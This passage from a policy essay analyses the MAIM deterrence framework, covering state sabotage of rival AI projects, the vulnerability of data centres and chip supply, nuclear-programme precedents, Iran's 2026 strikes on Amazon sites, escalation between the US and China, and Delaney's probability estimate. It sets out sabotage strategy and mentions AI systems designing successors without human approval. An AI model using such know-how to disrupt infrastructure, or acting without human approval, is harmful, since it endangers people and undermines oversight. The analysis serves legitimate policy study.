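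The danger is greatest when the threshold for an attack is vague and the rival has little information about the other side's progress. American officials might believe that their companies were well short of the threshold, while Chinese officials, working from a few leaks and satellite photographs, believed that the companies had passed it months ago. Each government would then see the other's next move as reckless. A rival could reduce this risk by stating clearly what kind of research it objects to while staying vague about how it would respond. For example, it could say that it would not accept AI systems designing their successors without human approval of each major step.

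Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to refine such warnings through regular talks. The new AI dialogue between the United States and China could do this, but the plans the two countries have announced do not cover which research either would treat as a bid for superiority.

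## Could sabotage stop an AI project?

A rival that recognised a bid for AI superiority in time would still need an effective attack, though not one that ended the project permanently. Even a six-month delay, which Delaney counts as effective sabotage, could matter to a country only about six months behind, as Wildeford and Delaney judged China to be in April 2025. If its own work continued undisturbed, that country could use the time to catch up before anyone began an intelligence recursion.

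In the decision rule, s is the chance that sabotage stops the bid. Such a delay counts towards s only if the rival can use the time to catch up, negotiate or attack again.

### Why AI projects look easy to disable

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can already sabotage the most advanced AI projects. The hardware costs billions of dollars and fills data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that underground construction takes three to five times as long.

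The largest AI data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks their construction through satellite images and public permits, and a foreign intelligence service could do the same. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

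Building underground would also make a bidder fall behind its rivals. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If an ordinary site takes a year to build, an underground one would take at least three. At the present rate, the record would grow about elevenfold in the two extra years, so the underground site would be obsolete when it opened unless its owners had planned for a far larger site than anyone else was building.

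Hendrycks and Khoja also call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax", which would help a rival interfere covertly. Delaney points out that if China tampered with an American model during training, or merely claimed that it had, the United States might not trust that model with military work. The developer could lose months checking or retraining the model, even if none of its chips were damaged. Rivals may lose this opportunity, though, if AI systems become good at finding and fixing security flaws, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect.

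The supply of chips is another weak point. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. Chips already installed would keep working, so a blockade would most harm a project that still needed more of them.

### How much an attack would have to destroy

AI companies add computing power so quickly that they can also replace it quickly. If a developer's computing power doubles every seven months, like the record for a single site, it is already planning to install as much in the next seven months as it has now. Even if an attack destroyed all its data centres, those new chips would bring it back to its old level in seven months, provided they kept arriving and it had somewhere to put them.

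More generally, if an attack destroys a share f of the developer's computing power, and that power would otherwise double every T months, the number of months it takes to regain the old level is

T × log₂(1 + f)

The table sets T at seven months and rounds the results. The last column assumes that the attacker also stops all chip deliveries for six months, after which they resume on the old schedule.

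| Share of computing power destroyed | Months to recover if chips keep arriving | Months to recover if deliveries stop for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7 |
| 25% | 2 | 8 |
| 50% | 4 | 10 |
| 100% | 7 | 13 |

An attacker who relied only on destruction would have to eliminate about 80 percent of the developer's computing power to delay it by six months. Stopping its chip deliveries for six months would cause the same delay. The supply chains may be a more important weakness than the data centres if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the chains are fragile. But a blockade would also hurt every other buyer of the same chips, and it would be too slow to stop a project that already had enough of them to begin a recursion.

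Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. If that figure describes the end of 2025 and OpenAI has since grown at the pace assumed above, it had about 5 million by November 2026. Epoch AI puts the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, at about 1 million. Destroying Abilene would then remove a fifth of OpenAI's computing power and delay the company by a little under two months. To cause a six-month delay, an attacker would have to destroy at least four sites of that size, or probably a larger number, since most sites are smaller.

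Attacking a handful of sites may therefore be enough to hold back one company, but an attack on a whole country's AI industry would more plausibly involve the hundreds of targets that Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn of. Epoch AI covers 36 large sites in just five American states (Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa). Other developers' sites, power supplies and chip factories would lengthen the list.

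A declared national bid is closer to this harder case. A government that had publicly committed to winning would not abandon the effort just because one company had lost its data centres. It could give the damaged project computers belonging to others.

Delaney thinks a high-altitude nuclear explosion could damage electronics across the United States and set AI development back by years. But that would be a nuclear attack, and few governments would choose it to gain time.

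### Moving the work elsewhere

Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could move its training to other data centres instead of waiting to rebuild. The 1.7 million chips attributed to OpenAI were about 11 percent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. If OpenAI had lost 80 percent of its capacity at that time, about an eighth of what those five companies owned would have been enough to replace it.

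The transfer would not be easy. Hardly any of these chips are idle, so the government or the cloud companies would have to push other customers out. Software written for one kind of chip may also run badly on another. But the leading developers have had some practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from several cloud companies.

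China has much less computing power to fall back on after an attack. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, about half of what OpenAI alone was using. An American attack on China's leading project might therefore cause a longer delay than a Chinese attack of the same size on an American one. This makes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction less mutual, since the United States is both more likely to bid for superiority and better able to withstand sabotage.

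### Distributed training

A developer could also avoid depending on one site by training a single model at several sites at once. This is difficult because the chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, and slow connections between sites leave them idle.

Large companies have made progress in training a single model across several sites that they own and can link by fast, dedicated cables. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its new AI site in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin so that the two could work on the same training job. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. Google's clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, each include several campuses. An attacker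 who wanted to stop a training run could no longer count on finding all of it in one place, but the sites depend on each other, so damage to one could hold up the rest.

Training on computers scattered around the world and connected by the ordinary internet is much less advanced. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters (the numbers a system adjusts as it learns) and learned from about a trillion fragments of text. Training it took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment. DeepSeek-R1, released two months later, took more than 60 times as many, and it was not the largest model of its day. A state could not have relied on scattered computers to hide or protect a leading project.

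The trend favours the defender, however, because some newer kinds of AI work are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which separate machines can make without constant contact. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on a scattered network.

An intelligence recursion might be even easier to disperse. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, which could think and write code in any data centres with room for them. They would still need large clusters to test their ideas on the biggest models, so attacking those clusters would slow them down but not stop them. If so, the recursion, which alarms rivals most, could be harder to disable than the giant training runs that now make AI projects so visible.

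The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney accepts that AI development may come to depend less on centralised computing, and suggests that states could agree to keep their computers together anyway. It would be hard to ask this of a state bidding for AI superiority, because dispersing its computers would be its best protection against sabotage when it most needed it.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

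An armed attack can damage commercial data centres, as Iran showed in March 2026. A few days after the United States and Israel began attacking the country, Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another came down near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, reported structural damage, loss of power and further damage from the water used to put out fires (Fortune, 2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

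About 60 Amazon services in the region went down at first, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers who had planned for losing only one zone had no working backup.

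Some customers recovered quickly. Careem, a Dubai company known for its ride-hailing app, moved its systems to another region overnight, according to daily.dev's *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers*. But at the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to the buildings to take several more months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted.

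Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that on 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS gave up on restarting several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. Customers who had kept data only in Bahrain and had not moved it in time lost it. Work continued on two other sites in the UAE. AWS said that most customers had been able to resume operations in other regions and that it was replacing the damaged infrastructure, but it gave no date for restoring its services.

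These strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the buildings are exposed. A few drones put large data centres out of action for half a year or more by damaging power supplies and starting fires, and an AI training site would be vulnerable to both. But Wildeford and Delaney are right that work can move elsewhere, since for most customers the disruption ended long before Amazon had repaired anything.

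A frontier developer could not move as easily as Careem. A ride-hailing company needs only a tiny part of Amazon's capacity, whereas a developer that lost a site like Abilene would need to replace the equivalent of a million chips. In Haranas's report, the head of an Amazon partner company stresses that computing capacity is already scarce. However, a trained model is a set of files, so a developer that kept copies elsewhere would be short of computers but would lose only the work done since the last copy.

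Iran also did not face the difficulties that China would. The Gulf sites were within range of cheap drones, stood in small countries that could not deter the attack, and belonged to a company whose home government was already bombing Iran. The largest American AI sites are in places such as Indiana, Tennessee and Texas. No report suggests that Iran interrupted the training of a leading AI model, so the strikes do not show how long such an attack would delay training.

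The strikes may also change how countries build. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. A country that has been attacked may accept the slower construction, which Hendrycks and his co-authors expect to discourage others from building underground.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

States have tried for decades to slow rivals' nuclear programmes, and their record is the best available guide to how targets respond. One of the most relevant cases is the attack on China's programme that the United States considered but never carried out. In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb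 would not matter enough to justify the risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb in October and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later.

A strike aimed mainly at plutonium production might have given China a grievance without stopping its first bomb. American analysts expected that bomb to use plutonium, and were surprised to learn from the test debris that it had used enriched uranium. They had underestimated what one of China's plants could produce.

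In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, but also set off a secret weapons programme. The delay is hard to express in months because Iraq had no full weapons programme before the raid. The new programme was inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed Iraq's defeat ended the effort.

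Covert sabotage has a similar record. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is thought to have disabled about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Estimates of the delay run from almost nothing to about two years. Iran replaced the machines, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000. A 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers cut that number by about two-thirds, far more than the worm had destroyed, although the United States withdrew in 2018.

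In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. It is hard to establish how long the delay was, or whether Iran redoubled its effort, because Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. Hendrycks and Khoja had offered the American campaign against Iran's programme as the model for MAIM, but that campaign has had to be repeated on a larger scale.

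In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that attacks were more likely when the two states had fought each other before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. States that felt seriously threatened were willing to accept substantial harm to their own interests.

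The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their interests diverge widely, so the first two conditions hold between them. The third would make an American attack on a Chinese project more likely than the reverse. But the dataset covers targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and it explains why states consider an attack, not whether the attack works. Several of the attacks in it, such as the Allied raids on heavy-water production in occupied Norway and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991, took place during wars already under way.

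### How far the comparison holds

Most of the countries that suffered these attacks were far weaker than their attackers. Iraq and Iran could not threaten Israel or the United States with nuclear retaliation, and could do little to stop repeated strikes. In a Chinese attack on an American AI project, the target would be the stronger power. The American deliberations over attacking China are a closer match, but China had no nuclear weapons yet, and the United States still held back.

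A physical attack would probably delay an AI project for less time than a similarly severe attack would delay a nuclear programme, unless the attacker could also cut off the supply of chips. A nuclear programme depends on material that is slow and difficult to make, so destroying a plant can set it back by years. An AI developer would lose machines that factories are already producing in growing numbers.

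A short delay may be worth more in AI, however. Israel would have gained nothing by delaying Iraq's bomb six months, but in a close race between two AI powers, six months could decide which began a recursion first. An attacker that only wanted to level the race could therefore settle for much less than Israel needed. This is the best reason to think sabotage could be worthwhile even if it never stopped a project.

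The lesson of Osirak seems to apply best to commercial AI. Iraq's effort was modest before the raid and had a great deal of room to expand. A government that has declared a bid and is already spending all it can has less room to expand its effort. But if China sabotaged an American company that was only pursuing profit, the US government might respond with the crash programme that the sabotage was meant to prevent, and build it at hidden, well-protected sites.

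An attacker that wanted to delay a project by more than a few months would have to strike repeatedly. Suppose each attack has an 80 percent chance of working, and each success delays the project by six months. To hold the project back for three years, the attacker would need six successes in a row, and the chance of that is about 26 percent. The real chance would be lower, because after one attack the developer would disperse its computers, tighten its security and watch for the next. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use the first delay to negotiate. Past cases support this. Inspectors dismantled what remained of Iraq's programme, though Iraq accepted them only after losing a war, and an agreement removed more of Iran's centrifuges than sabotage had.

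## Would the threat be believed, and could a conflict be contained?

A rival that could wreck an AI project might still be afraid to attack a nuclear power, and a bidder that counts on this fear will go ahead with the project. Deterrence therefore depends on what the bidder expects its rival to do, and on whether the two governments could keep an attack from growing into a war.

### The bidder's calculation

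As the section on MAIM explained, whether a bid pays depends on the chance that sabotage stops it (m), the bidder's gain from success (G), and its loss from sabotage beyond what abstaining would have cost (D). In this illustration, a government bids when

(1 − m) × G > m × D

Suppose success is worth 1 and sabotage would stop four bids in five (m = 0.8). If D is 0.1, the left side is 0.20 and the right side is 0.08, so the government bids even though it will probably fail. If D is 0.5, the right side rises to 0.40 and the government does not bid. The decision changes at D = 0.25.

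Rehman and his colleagues at RAND think D is close to zero, because a state that halts its programme ends up without one, just as a sabotaged state does. If D were 0.01, sabotage would have to work more than 99 percent of the time to deter a bid.

Doubts about whether the rival would attack weaken deterrence further. Sabotage stops a bid only if the rival attacks and the attack works. If the bidder sees a 60 percent chance that the rival will attack and a 50 percent chance that an attack would work, m is 0.3, and D would have to be more than twice the value of winning to deter the bid. Few things short of a major war would hurt the bidder that much. A rival with unreliable means of sabotage would therefore have to threaten something much worse than sabotage. But the more it would hurt the rival to carry out a threat, the less the bidder will believe it.

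Declaring the bid also changes the calculation, because a government that has promised to win suffers politically if it gives up. Suppose that success is worth 1, a sabotaged bid is worth −0.3, and m, the chance of sabotage, is again 0.8. A government that has promised nothing abstains, because its expected loss from bidding (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) exceeds its expected gain (0.2 × 1 = 0.20). If it has promised to win and abstaining is therefore worth −0.2, success is 1.2 better than abstaining and sabotage is only 0.1 worse. The expected gain rises to 0.24 and the expected loss falls to 0.08, so the government continues. Declared bids may therefore be both the most likely to provoke a rival and the least likely to be stopped by threats.

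### Slowing and exposing a determined bidder

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that gradually increasing the pressure would still slow a determined bidder and expose its intentions. They would also tie the threat of sabotage to especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, to give the bidder a reason to choose safer ones.

With m = 0.8, G = 1 and D = 0.1, a recursion has an expected value of 0.12 to the bidder. Suppose a slower programme, in which people still direct the research, would bring a gain of only 0.4, but rivals would mostly tolerate it, so m is 0.1. Its expected value is 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35. The bidder chooses the slower programme, although it would have attempted the recursion if that had been its only option. The threat can therefore change how a state competes even when D is too small to make it stop competing. This is the most persuasive part of the reply, but it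 works only if rivals can tell the two programmes apart.

The claim that pressure exposes a bidder is weaker. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a project is a bid for dominance, and mildly disrupts it as a warning. If 70 percent of ordinary projects would then drop the disputed work, but only 10 percent of real bids would, a project that continues has a 56 percent chance of being a bid. If it continues after a second warning, the chance rises to 79 percent.

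But an attack can also make an innocent government stubborn. If 70 percent of ordinary projects would carry on after the first warning, out of anger or fear of looking weak, the rival's estimate rises only from 30 to 36 percent, so the rival learns very little from its attack.

### Threats between nuclear powers

Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as a reason for a saboteur to fear nuclear retaliation, but its wording was more general than their summary. The review said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians or infrastructure. The Biden administration's 2022 review was more restrictive, but still relied on nuclear weapons to deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks".

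Neither wording settles whether an attack on an AI data centre would qualify. Blacking out a whole region to stop one project might, but spoiling a single training run probably would not. Chinese leaders would also doubt that a US president would answer an attack on a data centre with a nuclear strike, since China could then strike American cities. They could more easily believe a threat of sanctions or a matching attack on Chinese AI projects. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at CNAS, writes that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*).

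Even a small risk of nuclear war could restrain a rival, depending on how bad it thinks such a war would be compared with being dominated. In the first section's decision rule, the expected benefit of sabotage is q × s × L. Suppose the bid has a 60 percent chance of success (q = 0.6), sabotage has an even chance of working (s = 0.5), and nuclear war counts as a loss of 1. If the rival thinks domination is almost as bad as nuclear war (L = 0.8), it should accept up to a 24 percent risk of nuclear war to stop the bid. If it thinks nuclear war is ten times worse than domination (L = 0.1), it should accept no more than 3 percent. A threat to attack is therefore most believable from a government that thinks losing the AI race would be almost as bad as nuclear war.

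The bidder may misjudge how serious its rival is. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so American officials might dismiss a serious one as a bluff. China could show it was serious by starting with small acts of sabotage, but it would then take on some of the risk that a threat is meant to avoid.

Delaney also argues that a threat can work without being precise. No one knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would respond. Deterrence would be harder in AI than this comparison suggests, because bombing a data centre means attacking another power's territory, while a NATO country that shoots down a drone is defending its own airspace.

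### Keeping a strike limited

Nuclear powers have sometimes attacked each other's territory without starting a larger war. In May 2025, India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days, including on air bases, and then agreed to a ceasefire. But neither country was trying to destroy a project that the other considered essential to its future security.

An AI race also puts more pressure on leaders to respond quickly. If China set an American project back by six months, American leaders would expect China to use those months to catch up. They might attack Chinese data centres at once to restore their lead, even if they did not want a wider conflict.

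An attacker may also hit more than it meant to. Delaney warns that an attack on AI infrastructure may seem more escalatory than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. The Intercept (2026), reporting on Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres, notes that companies known for online shopping and search now work closely with armed forces. During a crisis over Taiwan, an American commander who suddenly lost cloud services might conclude that China was blinding the US military before an invasion. Building data centres in remote places would not prevent this if the same computers served both an AI laboratory and the armed forces.

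A Chinese missile strike on the American mainland would be especially hard to keep limited. The Chinese missiles known to have the range were built to carry nuclear warheads, and American officers tracking one would have only minutes to judge whether it carried one. The United States has more non-nuclear options against China because it can launch bombers and cruise missiles from nearby bases and ships. China would therefore have more reason than the United States to act covertly. Covert action is less likely to start a war immediately, but it is also less likely to convince the United States that China would go further.

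The risk of a wider war grows if one attack is not enough. In the previous section's example, a rival needed six successful attacks to hold a project back for three years. If each attack had a 3 percent chance of starting a wider war, the chance that at least one of the six would do so is about 17 percent. A rival might therefore accept the risk of a first strike and begin a campaign whose total risk is unacceptable.

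Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* calls the new channel between the United States and China an "emergency incident communication channel". An attacker could use it to explain that a strike was over, which could lower the risk. The channel would be least useful during covert sabotage, because the attacker would have to stay silent or lie. If the victim later discovered a lie, it would have little reason to trust the channel in the next crisis.

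### Delaney's 25 percent

Delaney's estimate, introduced in the section on MAIM, multiplies three probabilities: 70 percent that China expects near-total disempowerment, 60 percent that it then attacks effectively, and 60 percent that the United States then backs down. The same figures give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
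| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The most worrying figure is the 17 percent chance that China does serious damage to American AI projects and the United States carries on anyway, leaving China to choose between escalating and giving up. A war would be most likely to begin from this outcome, though it need not. The 28 percent includes failed attacks, so the chance that China attacks at all is higher than the combined 42 percent in the last two rows.

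Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that these events slow AI development by at least six months. But the second step already includes a six-month delay, whether or not the United States backs down, so on Delaney's figures the chance of that delay is 42 percent. The calculation also leaves out deterrence that works perfectly. If American leaders foresaw an attack and never began to race, China would not attack, and the second step would count as false. The 25 percent is best understood as the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then backs down.

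The next table shows how the 25 percent changes when one of the three figures is 20 points lower or higher and the other two stay the same.

| Step | Delaney's figure | Result if 20 points lower | Result if 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered | 70% | 18% | 32% |
| China attacks effectively | 60% | 17% | 34% |
| The United States backs down | 60% | 17% | 34% |
| All three together | – | 8% | 58% |

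Someone who shares Delaney's general outlook but is slightly more sceptical about each step could therefore put the probability of the whole sequence near 8 percent, while someone slightly less sceptical could think it more likely than not. Each of the three steps would have to be about 80 percent likely for the sequence to have an even chance.

The second step combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to cause a six-month delay. For example, a 75 percent chance that China attacks and an 80 percent chance that it succeeds would give Delaney's figure of 60 percent. If a national programme could move its work to other data centres, the chance of success might fall to 50 percent, which would make the overall result about 16 percent.

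### Whether the three steps are independent

Delaney treats the three steps as "largely independent", but the calculation does not require independence. The second figure is conditional on the first step having happened, and the third is conditional on the first two, so multiplying the three figures is valid however closely the steps are connected.

Whether the steps are independent would matter if someone had estimated each one separately. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be dramatic or gradual. If it is dramatic, China is 90 percent likely to fear disempowerment and, if afraid, 80 percent likely to attack effectively. If it is gradual, those probabilities are 50 and 40 percent. They average to Delaney's 70 and 60 percent, but both are higher when progress is dramatic. If the United States is 60 percent likely to back down in either case, the overall probability is about 28 percent,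 rather than the 25 percent found by multiplying 70, 60 and 60 percent.

Dramatic progress could also make Americans less willing to back down. If the chance that they back down is 40 percent when progress is dramatic and 80 percent when it is gradual, the result is about 22 percent. In these examples, the connections between the steps change the result by only about 3 points either way, much less than changing the three figures themselves does.

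The connections between these figures matter more when a government tries to change one of them. Delaney notes that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate strongly. Suppose Washington publicly commits itself to retaliation, and its chance of backing down therefore falls from 60 to 30 percent. If China did not believe the commitment and remained 60 percent likely to attack effectively, the chance of a confrontation in which neither side had yielded would rise from 17 to 29 percent. The commitment could deter many attacks and still make such a dangerous confrontation more likely, unless it cut the likelihood of an effective attack to below about 34 percent.

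A declared bid could have a similar effect by making it harder for the United States to yield. If the declaration lowered the chance of backing down from 60 to 40 percent and changed nothing else, the values in the last two rows of the first table would swap, giving a 25 percent chance that the United States pressed on and a 17 percent chance that it yielded.

Delaney gives several reasons why the United States might yield anyway. American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and a settlement in which both countries survived as great powers would meet most American aims. Opponents could create political pressure against a settlement by portraying it as weakness, but a president could say that the country was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. This explanation became more plausible in 2026, when Amodei and others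 in the American AI industry called for slower progress for reasons unrelated to Chinese threats.

### American strikes on Chinese data centres

In Delaney's example, China attacks the United States. Stokes considered the opposite case in *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report published on 27 August 2026. American companies were months ahead, but he thought China might make a surprise breakthrough and come close to AGI first.

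According to Wilkins, Stokes writes that a state that had fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through infiltration or cyberattacks. Stokes also considers air or missile strikes, noting that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". A French news report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, includes his warning that such strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

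The recommendation is more cautious than much of the coverage suggested. CNAS advises the US government to hold a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise might persuade officials that strikes would be a mistake, but Stokes wanted them to treat strikes as a real option, including preventive strikes before China had built AGI.

At the launch event on 3 September, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, as reported in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). They would also have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. He compared this with the way earlier policymakers had learned how nuclear weapons worked and then "worked backwards" to policy.

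William Hartung, an arms analyst at the non-profit Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He said that attacking data centres because of how China might later use them would be "the height of recklessness". His objection is strongest where intelligence is poor. Stokes's call for agencies to decide what evidence they need partly answers it, but does not address the larger problem that even an attack based on accurate intelligence could start a war.

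Chinese media quickly noticed the proposal. The portal China.com used Hartung's phrase in the headline of *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the state-backed Global Times, threatened that China would respond to such an attack with missiles against the American mainland and would not confine its retaliation to the Asia-Pacific (SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*).

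Hu has retired from the newspaper, and his threat is not government policy. But it plausibly reflects the pressure Chinese leaders would face after an attack on their territory. The two governments still agreed on an AI dialogue later in September despite the proposal, which suggests that official relations are calm for now.

### Whether norms are shifting

Hendrycks and Khoja predicted in 2025 that governments would become more willing to accept attacks on bids for superintelligence as they understood the danger. Public discussion has moved in that direction. In December 2025, a CNAS commentary (2025) described military preemption to stop anyone from building AGI as one extreme of the policy debate. Nine months later, a CNAS report recommended that the US government prepare for a version of it.

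Soldiers and military writers are also paying more attention to data centres. The Intercept describes the Iranian strikes of March 2026 as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point calls AI data centres "a new class of strategic targets" and argues that the largest will need defending as national assets. Its examples include an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a proposed campus in Utah with its own 9-gigawatt power station. A planner could more easily imagine a limited strike on one such site than one on an industry spread across hundreds of buildings.

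None of this shows that governments accept peacetime attacks on AI research. Iran was already at war and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The Modern War Institute's article is about defence. Stokes works at a think tank, and the reaction to his report suggests that many people still find strikes on civilian data centres outrageous. Governments already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of rivalry, so if they become less restrained, covert interference is likely to spread well before missile strikes become acceptable.

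Stokes's proposal also differs from MAIM in what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter particular activities, above all an intelligence recursion, and reject "AGI" as a threshold because it is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid. Stokes is concerned with China reaching AGI first, even if it has not declared a bid for dominance. A Chinese government that wanted to avoid an attack would not know what to stop doing, short of giving up its most advanced AI work.

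China could use the same argument against the United States. If falling behind in the race to AGI justified bombing the leader, China would have the stronger case for striking now, because American companies are ahead.
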